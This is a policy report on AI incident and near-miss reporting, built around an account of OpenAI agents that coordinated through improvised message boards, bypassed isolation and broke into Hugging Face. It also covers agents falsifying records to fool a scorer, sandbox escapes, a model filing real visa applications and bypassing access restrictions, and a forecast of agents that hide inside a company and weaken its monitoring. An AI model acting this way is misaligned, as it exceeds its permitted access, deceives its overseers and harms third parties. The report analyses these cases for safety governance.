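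But the conditions were less coincidental than the word "confluence" suggests. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. If OpenAI had assigned tasks evenly to 20,000 agents, about 4,400 would have faced an unsolved one. Agents with an unsolved task had a reason to look for other agents.

The behaviour behind the intrusion was not new. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about other unwanted activity by its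 models. The company still described the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case it had found.

In its summary, OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot", and it paused some training to strengthen its security. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, uses the same phrase and concludes that people may not get another warning this clear.

Cotra, giving a personal view, compared the intrusion with known cases from about six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or read answer files. By that comparison, the intrusion felt to Cotra more than halfway to an AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking over the AI company itself. In late August, Cotra expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside such a company, and could then weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models into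 the group. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide might leave no such record.

The "halfway" figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do by the end of February 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. Cotra's point about visibility is stronger. Investigators could reconstruct the July events largely because the agents wrote down their plans in plain language, and later models may not do so.

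OpenAI could be right that this combination of conditions seldom occurs, and Cotra could also be right that the next serious case will be harder to see. They disagree most about whether the main problem was an unusual test or what the models had learned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, sides with Cotra on this question and criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

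Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from the design of the environment and management's decisions. They add that it could help the company defend itself in the official inquiries now under way. The timeline gives their argument considerable support. People chose the shared login, left the evaluations unmonitored, let the run continue on 27 June and restarted the tests on 7 July. A different choice at any of these points might have prevented the intrusion, whatever the models had learned.

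OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the run if the alert had counted as severe enough.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, so it does not show how well the monitoring would catch something new. If alerts fall, OpenAI will not know whether models are misbehaving less or the monitors are missing more, unless it checks how much planted misbehaviour the monitors catch.

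## What AI incident records and reporting rules capture

Only OpenAI can check its alerts against its logs. Researchers studying how often AI systems nearly cause harm have relied mainly on public databases, which draw mostly on news stories. These databases can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. The companies that build AI models have better records, but few laws require them to share any.

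### Public databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a public leaderboard encourages people to send more. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news outlets for events that fit the OECD's definitions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm.

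All three can include near misses, because the AI Incident Database accepts near harm and the OECD counts near misses as hazards. But someone has to publish the event first, and an event that harmed nobody rarely makes the news. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

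Failures that pass between systems are even harder to find in these records. MIT's scheme has 24 categories of harm, including one for risks from multiple agents, and an OECD template for incident reports includes a question about whether several interacting systems contributed. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. A label such as "multi-agent" doesn't show which system's output led to the next failure, so researchers could not estimate a propagation rate from it. The schemes classify causes and harms, so an analyst scoring a near miss would have to search the original reports for the barriers that failed or held.

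### Why a count of news stories is not a rate

The number of entries in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails, and what share of failures reaches the press. Suppose a database gains 100 entries one year and 200 the next. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

| | Tasks | Failures per million tasks | Share that reaches the press | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
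| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if agents fail more often | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if journalists pay more attention | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if agents are safer but do more work | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 200 |

AI incidents drew more attention in 2026. Within days of OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge after July, partly because people were looking harder at earlier months.

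Incident counts also depend on where one incident ends and the next begins. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A database could record that episode as one incident or as many thousands. It could also list an event twice if two newspapers describe it differently enough.

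NASA uses such figures sensibly in aviation. It warns against treating voluntary reports as statistics but treats their number as a minimum. Its reporting system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, so at least that many overshoots occurred. Such a count may be enough to show that a problem deserves attention, but a rise or fall in it is much harder to interpret.

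### The companies' own counts

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's unnamed sources listed escapes from sandboxes, message boards, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm.

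The total is hard to interpret because it combines successful attempts with failed ones, and real-world events with tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. METR had documented only 44 incidents in a report that May, although four large developers had given it non-public information. The difference probably comes more from how people searched and what they counted than from any change in the models.

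Anthropic has published a figure with a clearer denominator. Its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial test runs in which it could not complete the task without escaping. The figure therefore estimates how often the model tries to escape when it has no permitted way to finish. If one ordinary task in 1,000 were like that, and the model never tried to escape otherwise, the rate in ordinary use would be 0.0015%, or 15 attempts per million tasks.

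A low rate can produce more events than a high one when it applies to many more tasks. At 1.5%, 2,000 adversarial runs would produce 30 attempts. At 15 per million, 100 million ordinary tasks would produce 1,500. Someone who compared only the rates might ignore ordinary use, even though the totals alone would make it seem the more dangerous setting. Neither the rates nor the totals show how many attempts would succeed.

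Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and told each agency.

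*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives more detail about the visa form. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Across May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. As with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, the trouble began when the model could not complete its task in the intended way. This similarity is a useful lead in the search for a common path to such incidents, but a few cases cannot show how often models take it.

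In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Delays like this make the most recent months in any company's record look safer than they were, because nobody has found some of the events yet.

### How aviation gets people to report

In 1966 Bobbie Allen, an American aviation safety official, called the country's unused information about incidents a "sleeping giant". Allen blamed fear of lawsuits, regulation and punishment for the lack of reports. Ten years later the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to deal with that fear.

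NASA runs the system. Unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who sees a close call sends in a report, with any contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's staff can call the person with questions. They then return the strip, remove anything else that would identify the person, and add the report to a public database. If the problem looks serious, they also alert airlines or others who could fix it.

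People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA will not penalize someone who broke a rule by mistake if no accident followed and they can show the returned strip. A person can use this protection only once every five years but can file any number of reports.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency to run the system as one of the main design decisions. A neutral agency without enforcement powers could suit AI too. An engineer could tell it about a test in which AI agents had escaped, and it could warn other developers within days.

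Anonymity would be weaker because only a few companies train the most advanced models. Removing OpenAI's name from a report on the Hugging Face intrusion would hide little from anyone in the industry. Immunity is also harder to arrange. The FAA can promise not to penalise a pilot, but an AI company may also fear lawsuits from people its agents have affected, and a regulator usually cannot waive those claims.

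AI has one advantage over aviation because a company can log every action its agents take, whereas aviation's reporting system captures only what people notice and choose to report. An agency could check a random sample of these logs against the voluntary reports to estimate what share of problems people report.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

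- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

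Only the fourth kind can include a near miss. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but not of near misses. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

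At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The intrusion had caused no deaths or injuries, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, who had reviewed that category's conditions in July, thought that the agents had arguably used deception. They also thought that the test was arguably not designed to provoke deception, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and did not expect an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the intrusion had to materially increase catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

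Evidence from August makes it easier to argue that deception occurred, since METR found that agents had falsified some of their records. But the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, and it is no clearer whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the law gets the order of events wrong, because a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may need that investigation to find out whether a model deceived it.

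The laws also judge each event separately. If one flaw in a forecasting agent costs each of 900 retailers $20,000, the total is $18 million, but no single loss looks alarming. Gomez and colleagues point out that European financial rules require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, while SB 53 has no such provision. The researchers built a set of eight criteria that does combine them and tried it on ten AI incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for no international response. One of the alerts, triggered by a criterion for near misses, concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The actual harm was modest, but an attacker could have caused far more.

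Reporting rules also leave gaps in who has to report. New York's law covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this misses risks from agents, which depend more on the agents' autonomy, tools and setting. They also cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models powered a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) and adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of an open model cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so such a cascade could grow large before anyone with a duty to report knew about it.

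Companies may not comply even where the law imposes a duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### Proposals since the intrusion

In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed definition, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Because it says "could", the definition includes some near misses. But it seems to leave out events inside the developer's own systems, such as the message boards that preceded the intrusion.

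GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from 18 September, goes further by recommending mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Internal use matters because companies use their strongest models before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

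GovAI's recommendations to lawmakers also include independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data companies must keep, and better ways to identify whose agent did something. The Hugging Face case supports the last two, because OpenAI's repairs erased the first message board and the two companies took days to realise that they were investigating the same event. GovAI would also test a "safe harbour", which protects companies that report early and candidly from some penalties, and would have regulators check that developers fix what went wrong. OpenAI notified European authorities of the intrusion, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

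METR called for root-cause investigations soon after OpenAI's July disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would need full transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then test whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation in August met only part of this request.

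On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not this affects anyone outside. A "control near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under these definitions, agents that break out of a sandbox and harm nobody have caused an incident, although a safety engineer would call it a near miss.

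The choice of definition greatly affects which events a government would hear about. The table applies three definitions to recent events. Except for the California officials' ruling, the answers are judgements based on the definitions' wording.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | US guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents bypass isolation to use a message board inside OpenAI | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, as a control incident |
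| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes, as a control incident |
| A model submits 20 real visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, as a control incident |

The guidance gives companies channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also advises developers to agree on severity scores in advance and to keep agents to their intended ways of communicating. Earlier in October, a new White House task force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, so a stricter federal system may follow.

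Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The proposal was still a bill when the article was published on 18 November. A standing board could at least compare incidents from different companies, which investigators invited by a single company would struggle to do.

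### Objections to wider reporting

Volume is the most obvious problem. If a specialist needed an hour for each of 30,000 cases, 15 people would need about a year to read them all. The nuclear programme handled 165 reports in 2024 by screening out most of them quickly, but it had event trees to screen with. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine minor events, with fast individual reports only for the most severe. Gomez and colleagues propose a threshold for persistent harms that responds to abnormal changes in their rate, as banks do with losses from fraud. Both ideas would reduce the burden, but the second works only if companies also report how much their systems are used.

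Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want. Hoefer sees a growing tension, because reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A safe harbour would help, but a broad one could protect a company that ignored repeated warnings. Aviation's limits on such protection are a reasonable model. Protection could cover prompt reports of unintended events that caused no serious harm, and lapse if the same failure kept happening.

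Reports can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October disclosure, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A government agency could receive the full account and publish a shorter one later. But outsiders working with public facts produced some of the best analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, and withholding details could prevent such work.

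The most serious objection for research seems to be that companies can choose the definition that lets them stay silent. The same event might count as a control incident, an ordinary security breach or an expected test result. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, which gives a developer a reason to describe its tests broadly. The federal guidance excludes actions that the operator or an adversary instructed, but when several agents are involved, it is unclear which actions count as instructed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused until another posted "GO". If the second agent had belonged to another company, the first agent's company could have argued that its agent was following an adversary's instructions.

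Reporting rules would be harder to avoid if they depended on events that can be recorded in a log, such as an agent connecting to a network address outside its permitted list. Investigators could settle questions of intent and deception afterwards.

### Data that could test whether near misses predict worse failures

The existing records cannot show whether AI near misses predict larger failures. Press reports lack exposure figures, and the companies' totals mix different test conditions. A useful record of each near miss would include:

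- the number of similar tasks the agents did, and under what conditions;
- the model version, tools and permissions;
- which barriers failed and which held;
- which earlier outputs the agent had used, including those from other companies' agents;
- the date of the event and the date someone noticed it.

Researchers would also need records of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs with a message board like those at OpenAI later reached an outside system, compared with 20 of 100,000 runs without one. A board would then be a strong warning, with a risk of 2% rather than 0.02%, even though 98% of runs with a board never reached an outside system. Half of the breaches would still occur in runs without a board.

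Waiting for enough serious failures to test whether near misses predict them would take too long. Suppose researchers split 1,000 groups of agents into halves by their rate of near misses, and the half with more near misses really has twice as many serious failures. The researchers would need about 70 serious failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five serious failures a year, that would take 14 years, and the models would have changed many times by then.

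A faster test would use a less serious outcome, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system. If 1% of 30,000 internal cases led to such access, companies would already have 300 examples. Fewer than 300 would be independent, because hundreds of agents can take part in one event, as they did in July. The result would also apply only to milder failures, and researchers would have to argue separately that catastrophic failures develop in the same way.

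Even a strong correlation would not show that removing a near miss prevents the larger failure. AI companies can test this with an experiment that airlines cannot run. In a properly isolated test environment, a company could close the shared message boards in a randomly chosen half of its runs. If attempts to reach outside systems fell only in those runs, the company would know that the message boards were part of the cause.
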